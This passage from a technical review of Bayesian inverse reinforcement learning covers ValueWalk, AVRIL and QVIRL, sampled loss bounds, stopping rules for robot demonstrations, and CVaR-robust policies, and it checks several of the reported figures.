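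The continuous version also drops the determinant, because the number of parameters generally differs from the number of rewards and the simple change of variables does not apply. The algorithm multiplies the reward prior by the likelihood, without a separate prior on θ. This can leave some values unconstrained. Suppose the observer sees the agent move from A to B and then stay in B, and evaluates the prior only at those two state-action pairs. The value of staying in A then appears only in the likelihood, which approaches a positive limit as that value falls towards minus infinity. If the network could set every Q-value freely, the posterior would have an infinite integral. A small network cannot set them freely, because its outputs share parameters, but the posterior then depends partly on the network's architecture.

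Bajgar and colleagues describe a version for finite MDPs that also infers the transition probabilities when they are unknown. It proposes a transition matrix together with the Q-values, places a prior on the matrix, and includes the observed transitions in the likelihood.

### Three control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft). They mainly compared it with AVRIL, a method Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021.

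AVRIL uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it fits the posterior as closely as possible. One network gives a mean and a variance for the reward, and another gives a single Q-function. Training maximises

log-likelihood of the actions − distance of the reward distribution from the prior + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where q is the fitted reward distribution. The last term asks that the reward implied by the Q-function be probable under q, and λ sets how strictly. AVRIL thus also gets from Q-values to rewards without planning, but it keeps only one Q-function, whereas ValueWalk samples many.

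The learners received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrated trajectories and no access to a simulator. Bajgar and colleagues repeated each test with five sets of demonstrations and ran each resulting policy for 300 episodes. ValueWalk and AVRIL both performed nearly as well as the expert with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk reached that level with fewer.

ValueWalk and AVRIL differed more clearly in how well they predicted held-out expert actions. ValueWalk's predictions became more accurate and more certain as it saw more trajectories. AVRIL's accuracy improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, where its average log probability started at about −10, compared with −1.4 for random guessing among the four actions. AVRIL had therefore given almost no probability to many of the actions the expert took, which suggests that it overfitted the first few demonstrations.

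None of these measures uses the inferred rewards. ValueWalk's learner chose actions from its sampled Q-values, and the prediction test also concerns actions. So the experiments are good evidence that averaging over many Q-functions helps when there are few demonstrations, but they don't show how accurate the inferred rewards were. The prior may not have been well suited to recovering them, because it had a standard deviation of 1, whereas Lunar Lander gives a reward of 100 for landing and −100 for crashing.

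ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run, with the larger runs on a graphics card, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk's networks were small. Assuming they gave one output per action, they had about 60 parameters for CartPole and 900 for Lunar Lander, where AVRIL's usual Q-network has about 5,000. AVRIL did no better when Bajgar and colleagues shrank its networks to match. Almost all of ValueWalk's computation happens during training, and once trained, it picks an action in less than a millisecond.

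### Samplers from 2025 and 2026

Planning has not disappeared from newer samplers. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer the rewards of several experts whose demonstrations arrive unlabelled. Each pass of their sampler goes through two updates:

1. It reassigns every demonstration. The chance of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size times the likelihood under its reward, and there is always some chance of starting a new group.
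2. It proposes a small random change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

Computing each likelihood takes 100 sweeps of soft value iteration. ValueWalk's shortcut can't be applied directly because the reward has 16 weights for 100 states, and almost no list of 100 values corresponds to any choice of those weights.

On 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts, the sampler found two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly in 134 seconds, but it recovered the weights poorly. Scaled to length one, they were on average 1.36 away from the true weights, only slightly closer than two random directions in 16 dimensions, which are typically 1.41 apart. Some of the error may come from features that never mattered on this grid, but the chain was also too short to explore the weights. With random changes of size 0.01, a weight drifts by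 only about 0.22 in 500 passes even if the sampler accepts every proposal, much less than the prior's standard deviation of 1.

Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the demonstrations among several processor cores. In a shorter run of 100 passes, eight cores were 4.8 times as fast as one, but a score for the grouping (1 is perfect, about 0 is random) fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each core slightly changed its own copy of the weights, so the program that merged the results treated copies of one group as different groups.

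*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) addresses the risk of getting stuck at one peak in a related problem. It samples Q* for an agent that observes rewards and must work out how to act, which is the reverse of IRL. When the agent has seen only part of the environment, many Q-functions satisfy the Bellman equations it knows about, and the posterior can have an awkward, non-convex shape. The paper runs HMC inside sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of gradually sharper distributions. The population can keep samples near several peaks, whereas a single chain may stay near one. ValueWalk also samples Q-values, so it could use the same technique, although a population multiplies the computation.

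In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) study agents who care about each other's rewards as well as their own. The weight on others' rewards is positive for altruists and negative for antagonists. One of their methods first computes a posterior over the agents' policies from the demonstrations, then a posterior over rewards given those policies. It replaces the softmax assumption with a prior on how close to optimal the policies are, much as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had suggested for a single agent in 2011. In the 2025 experiments, it did significantly better than methods that assume a particular form of behaviour.

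Bajgar and several of the same colleagues have moved from sampling to variational inference for larger problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and computes the rewards from them with the same rearranged Bellman equation. The method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, which no MCMC sampler for the softmax likelihood has done. On small grids, the paper uses ValueWalk's samples as the reference for judging its approximation.

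## 2018 to 2026: what posterior samples are used for and how accurate they are

A single inferred reward gives one estimate of a policy's expected return. With several hundred samples from the reward posterior, a program can calculate the expected return under each sampled reward and measure the spread. Since 2018, researchers have used this spread to bound how much a learned policy might lose, to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations, and to find policies that do acceptably well under most plausible rewards.

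In the two-state example, suppose again that a = 0, b is uniform between −1 and 1, β = 5, and the agent moves from A to B once. A learner in A plans to move to B and stay there. This plan loses nothing if b is positive, but it loses 9|b| if b is negative, because the learner should then have stayed in A. The posterior probability that b is negative is 15%. The average loss is 0.34, but there is a 5% chance that the loss exceeds 2.6 and a 1% chance that it exceeds 5.7. The posterior mean of b (0.42) and the MAP value (1) are both positive, so the plan would appear to lose nothing if the learner used only one of them.

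### Bounding the loss of a policy

Brown and Niekum turned this calculation into an upper bound on the loss of any policy, whether a program learned it from the demonstrations or someone wrote it by hand. With n posterior samples, the method works as follows:

1. Sample feature weights with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the sum of their absolute values at one. Without a fixed scale, doubling the reward would double the loss.
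2. For each sampled reward R_i, solve the MDP and compute the loss Z_i = V*(R_i) − V^π(R_i), averaged over the possible starting states.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a quantile α, such as 0.95, and return the k-th smallest loss, where

k = nα + 1.645 √(nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Without the square-root term, k would give roughly the sample quantile, which falls below the true quantile about half the time. The number of samples below the true quantile has a binomial distribution with mean nα and variance nα(1 − α), and the square-root term raises k enough to give 95% confidence that the bound is at least the true quantile. With the 495 samples from Brown and Niekum's grid runs and α = 0.95, k is 478, so the bound is the 18th-largest loss.

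The quantile α accounts for uncertainty about the reward, which only more demonstrations can reduce. The 95% confidence level accounts for the separate uncertainty from drawing a finite number of samples, and a longer chain helps reduce it.

The formula also assumes independent samples. If correlation reduced the 495 samples to 50 effective ones, no choice of k would give 95% confidence, because even the largest of 50 independent losses has only a 92% chance of exceeding the 95% quantile. Reaching 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99.

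### How tight the bound is

Earlier bounds by Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2008) are based on how often the expert encounters each feature. They must hold for every possible reward, including those that the expert's actions make very improbable.

Brown and Niekum compared their bound with Syed and Schapire's on 200 random grids of 81 squares, with eight types of terrain and γ = 0.9. The expert was optimal, each demonstration had 100 steps, and the sampler used β = 100. The table shows the average amount by which the sampled bounds exceeded the true loss, except for Syed and Schapire, where it shows the bound itself.

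| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, 95% quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Sampled, 99% quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

On these grids, two squares can differ in reward by at most 1, so no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound is therefore useless at all three sizes. Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the sampled bound from a single demonstration.

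That number seems to come from the wrong settings. Syed and Schapire's formula gives 142.59 for γ = 0.95 and a confidence level of 5%, but the experiment used γ = 0.9 and a confidence level of 95%. With the stated settings, the formula gives about 11,800 demonstrations, which hardly changes the conclusion.

However, the accuracy of the sampled bound depends on the reward prior and the value of β, neither of which the older bound needs. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, and the sampled bound often failed when they set β too high for a noisy demonstrator.

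The posterior also helped to rank policies in a simulated driving task. Brown and Niekum used one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps to bound the losses of three policies. One drove safely and preferred the right lane, one changed lanes at random and ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature counts ranked the safe driver worst, at 5.51, compared with 4.11 for the driver that tried to hit other cars. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, so its feature counts were very different from those of a driver that kept to the right. The bound computed from posterior samples ranked the three correctly, at 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, because the likelihood accounts for which actions the demonstrator chose when a collision was possible.

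### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues used nearly the same bound to let a robot decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. They divided the loss by the gap between the optimal policy and a random one:

normalised regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random)

An optimal policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1, so a user can set a threshold without knowing the units of the reward. After each demonstration, the robot samples the posterior again and computes the bound on the 95% quantile. It stops once the bound is at or below the threshold.

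In the two-state example, a random policy starting in A earns 4.5b on average. A learner that goes to B therefore has a normalised regret of 0 if b is positive and 2 if b is negative. The probability of a negative b is 15% after one observed move, 5.5% after two and 2.2% after three. With the exact posterior, the rule would stop after the third move for any threshold below 2. A drawback of normalising is that a b of −0.001 counts as heavily as a b of −1, although the learner loses almost no reward.

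Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated tasks against two simpler rules. One stopped when the learned policy had not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stopped when the policy predicted every action in a set of held-out demonstrations. On the grid and driving tasks, the Bayesian rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule, and its decisions were nearly always right. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations on these tasks but made many more wrong decisions. A policy can stay the same because the latest demonstrations repeated earlier information.

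In a study with 11 people, the Bayesian rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. In the driving task, it stopped after 25%, compared with 69% and 60%. Participants also rated the Bayesian rule's policies higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of their demonstrations, 14% were suboptimal on the grid and 8% in the driving task, so the rule does not require a perfect teacher.

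Trinh and colleagues report that Syed and Schapire's bound would require 3.65 million demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1. The formula gives this number only if 0.1 is a loss in raw reward units, but their threshold is a fraction of the gap between the optimal and random policies. If that gap were 5 reward units, the bound would require about 146,000 demonstrations, which is still far too many.

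The stopping rule's 95% confidence applies to each check separately, so a robot that checks after every demonstration has repeated chances to end the teaching too early because of sampling error.

### Policies for the worst tenth of rewards

A bound on a policy's loss measures its risk but does not show how to find a safer policy. Brown and Niekum tried changing one action at a time to lower the 99% quantile of the loss. Finding the policy that minimizes a quantile of the loss is NP-hard in general, and a quantile does not reflect how large the losses beyond it are.

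*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) replaced the quantile with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. With a fraction of one tenth, CVaR is a policy's average return under the tenth of the sampled rewards where it does worst.

In the two-state example after one observed move, going to B returns 3.8 on average. In the worst tenth of the posterior, b averages −0.35, so going to B returns −3.1. Staying in A returns 0 whatever b is, so the policy for the mean reward goes to B and the CVaR policy stays in A. After two observed moves, the worst-tenth return from going to B is still negative, at −0.5. After three, it is 0.7, so both policies go to B.

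The program cannot pick out the worst rewards in advance and solve one MDP for their average, because which rewards are worst depends on the policy. Brown, Niekum and Petrik used an equivalent formula, shown here for the worst tenth:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − 10 × the average of max(0, σ − return under R_i)]

The method represents a policy by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The return under every sampled reward is linear in those numbers, so a linear program can find σ and the best policy together. This program solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. The full method maximises λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR. Setting λ = 1 gives the policy that is optimal for the mean reward, which Ramachandran and Amir had proved to be the best policy on average.

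A policy that optimizes CVaR may choose actions at random. In the fork-and-hall problem, suppose the rewards of the two rooms are (3, −1) or (−1, 3) with equal probability. Both rooms have a mean reward of 1, so maximizing the mean reward doesn't favor either. Always choosing the same room returns −8.1 in the worse case, while tossing a coin at the hall returns 8.1 on average under both reward functions. A single run of the random policy still has a 50% chance of ending in the bad room, because CVaR measures the risk of having the wrong reward function and averages over chance within a run.

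The worst cases also make up a small part of the sample. In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts of an ageing machine. Leaving the parts alone had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one. The policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced anything. The policy optimized for the worst 1% of cases always replaced parts in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes did so in the second and third. This policy came from 2,000 sampled rewards, so it depended on about 20 of them.

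Which rewards count as the worst also depends on the overall level of each reward, which behaviour does not reveal. Suppose (0, 1) and (0, −0.5) are equally probable in the two-state example, and a learner in A maximises its return under the worse of the two. Staying returns 0 under both rewards, while going to B returns −4.5 under the second, so the learner stays. Subtracting 20 from both numbers in the first reward gives (−20, −19). An agent with this reward behaves as before, but under it the learner earns −200 by staying and −191 by going. The first reward is now the worse one for both choices, so the learner goes to B.

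Brown, Niekum and Petrik also offered a version that subtracts the demonstrator's return under each sampled reward. In an MDP that never ends, this cancels the arbitrary level of each sampled reward. They tested both versions at full caution on a grid where one demonstration had avoided red squares. The version relative to the demonstrator avoided red altogether, while the plain version took a shortcut through one red square because some sampled rewards were negative on every square, which made it better to leave quickly.

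*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises the same kind of objective by taking gradient steps on the policy. According to the paper, a cautious learner can still outperform a poor demonstrator where the posterior leaves little doubt about which states are good or bad.

### The 2026 test on 100 grids

All these uses depend on the tails of the posterior, so a method's accuracy there matters. In August 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared two approximations, its own QVIRL and the older AVRIL, with ValueWalk, the sampler that proposes Q-values instead of rewards. The test used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of at most five steps each. ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples per grid.

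| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |

AVRIL is overconfident. It fits a single Q-function, so its reward distribution leaves out the uncertainty about which policy is optimal. Its results also depend heavily on λ, the setting that ties rewards to Q-values. On a grid of nine squares, λ = 0.1 returned almost exactly the prior, while λ = 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty. The larger test gave AVRIL an advantage by using a λ tuned on ten extra grids to match ValueWalk.

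The prior alone would have done almost as well as ValueWalk and QVIRL, and much better than AVRIL. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would have covered the truth 90% of the time. If the 3 in the prior N(−1, 3) is a standard deviation, that method's average log density would have been −2.52. ValueWalk's was −2.43, so the demonstrations raised the density at the true reward by only about 9%. The gain was small because 25 steps contain little information about 64 separate rewards.

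Comparing the methods' predicted policies is therefore more informative. On average, 21% of the probability in QVIRL's predicted policy would have to move to other actions to match that of ValueWalk, the reference, compared with 25% for AVRIL. QVIRL is only slightly closer to the reference on this measure, although its intervals are much better than AVRIL's.

The learned policies differed more. Returns are again scaled from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the optimal one:

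| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's samples, the CVaR policy scored 2.2 points higher than the mean policy in the worst tenth and 4.4 lower on average. Under the true reward, the two policies differed by 0.4, well within the standard errors of 1.8 for the mean policy and 1.3 for the CVaR policy. Those errors imply that the standard deviation of returns between grids was about 18 for the mean policy and 13 for the CVaR policy, so the CVaR policy's results were more even but no better on average. With QVIRL, the CVaR policy scored 17 points lower on average and less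 than one point higher in the worst tenth, which suggests that QVIRL's approximation is weakest in the tail.

The simulated demonstrator chose by a softmax over Q* with β = 2, and all the methods assumed this, so the test checks the inference but not whether people choose this way. A smaller test with QVIRL varied the assumed β. With few demonstrations, predictions were better when the method assumed a noisier expert (a lower β) than the simulated one, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' advice to underestimate β when in doubt. The expert in this test also chose by softmax, so the test does not cover the systematic mistakes that people make.

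### Where researchers still use MCMC

The 2026 comparison used MCMC as the reference for judging QVIRL, a faster method. Bajgar and colleagues argued in 2024 that sampling still has a role because it makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. QVIRL fits a normal distribution, which suits these grids with their normal priors but would suit the fork-and-hall posterior less well, because that posterior has two peaks and a normal distribution has only one.

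Researchers also still use MCMC in small studies of active learning, where the program chooses the state from which the expert gives the next demonstration. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with grids of 36 and 49 squares. For each possible starting state, their program simulates demonstrations τ under the sampled rewards and averages

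log Pr(τ | R) − log [the average of Pr(τ | R′) over all samples R′]

The result estimates how much a demonstration from that state would reveal about the reward. An earlier method picked the starting state that led to the most unpredictable actions. On one of the grids, it kept choosing a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert's choices are random and contain no information about the reward. The new formula scores that square zero, because the expert would behave the same way there under every sampled reward.

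*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extended this work to grids of up to 100 squares and aimed directly at a policy that is probably close to optimal. On a grid with two possible starting squares, one version of the method reached zero regret within 50 single-action queries. The paper also proves an upper bound on the expected number of queries. With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and tolerated regret and failure probability both set to 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion, which is too large to help in planning a study.

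Katupilla and Lakshminath's 2026 sampler also ran on a grid of 100 squares. With three kinds of expert instead of two, it found the right number of groups but put many demonstrations in the wrong group (a score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect) because some experts behaved alike.

For larger problems, approximations have taken over. The table lists the largest problem described so far for each approach:

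| Approach | Largest problem | What makes it feasible |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 1,000 states, each with its own reward | Reuses the previous policy |
| ValueWalk | Lunar Lander, with eight measurements per state | Samples a small Q-network |
| Bayesian REX | Five Atari games, 200,000 samples | Uses rankings and fixed features |
| QVIRL | Two Atari games, from raw pixels | Fits a normal distribution to Q-values |

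Bayesian REX, the ranking method of Brown and colleagues, shows that MCMC can handle Atari games if the likelihood does not need Q*. QVIRL keeps the softmax likelihood over Q* and takes stacks of four 84 × 84 pixel images as input. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, which gives no posterior.

No reference posterior exists for these games, so nobody can check QVIRL's intervals against one, as was done on the small grids. Its average log-likelihood for held-out expert actions was −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, much better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. But if these are averages per action, giving equal probability to each of the six actions in either game would score −1.79, which is better than QVIRL's score in both. QVIRL would then still be overconfident about the expert's choices, even though it plays well.

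Researchers have also applied Bayesian IRL to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on AVRIL's variational approach and does not use MCMC. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over a language model's objectives from demonstrations as the first stage of an audit. It applies this method to toxic and to helpful behaviour.
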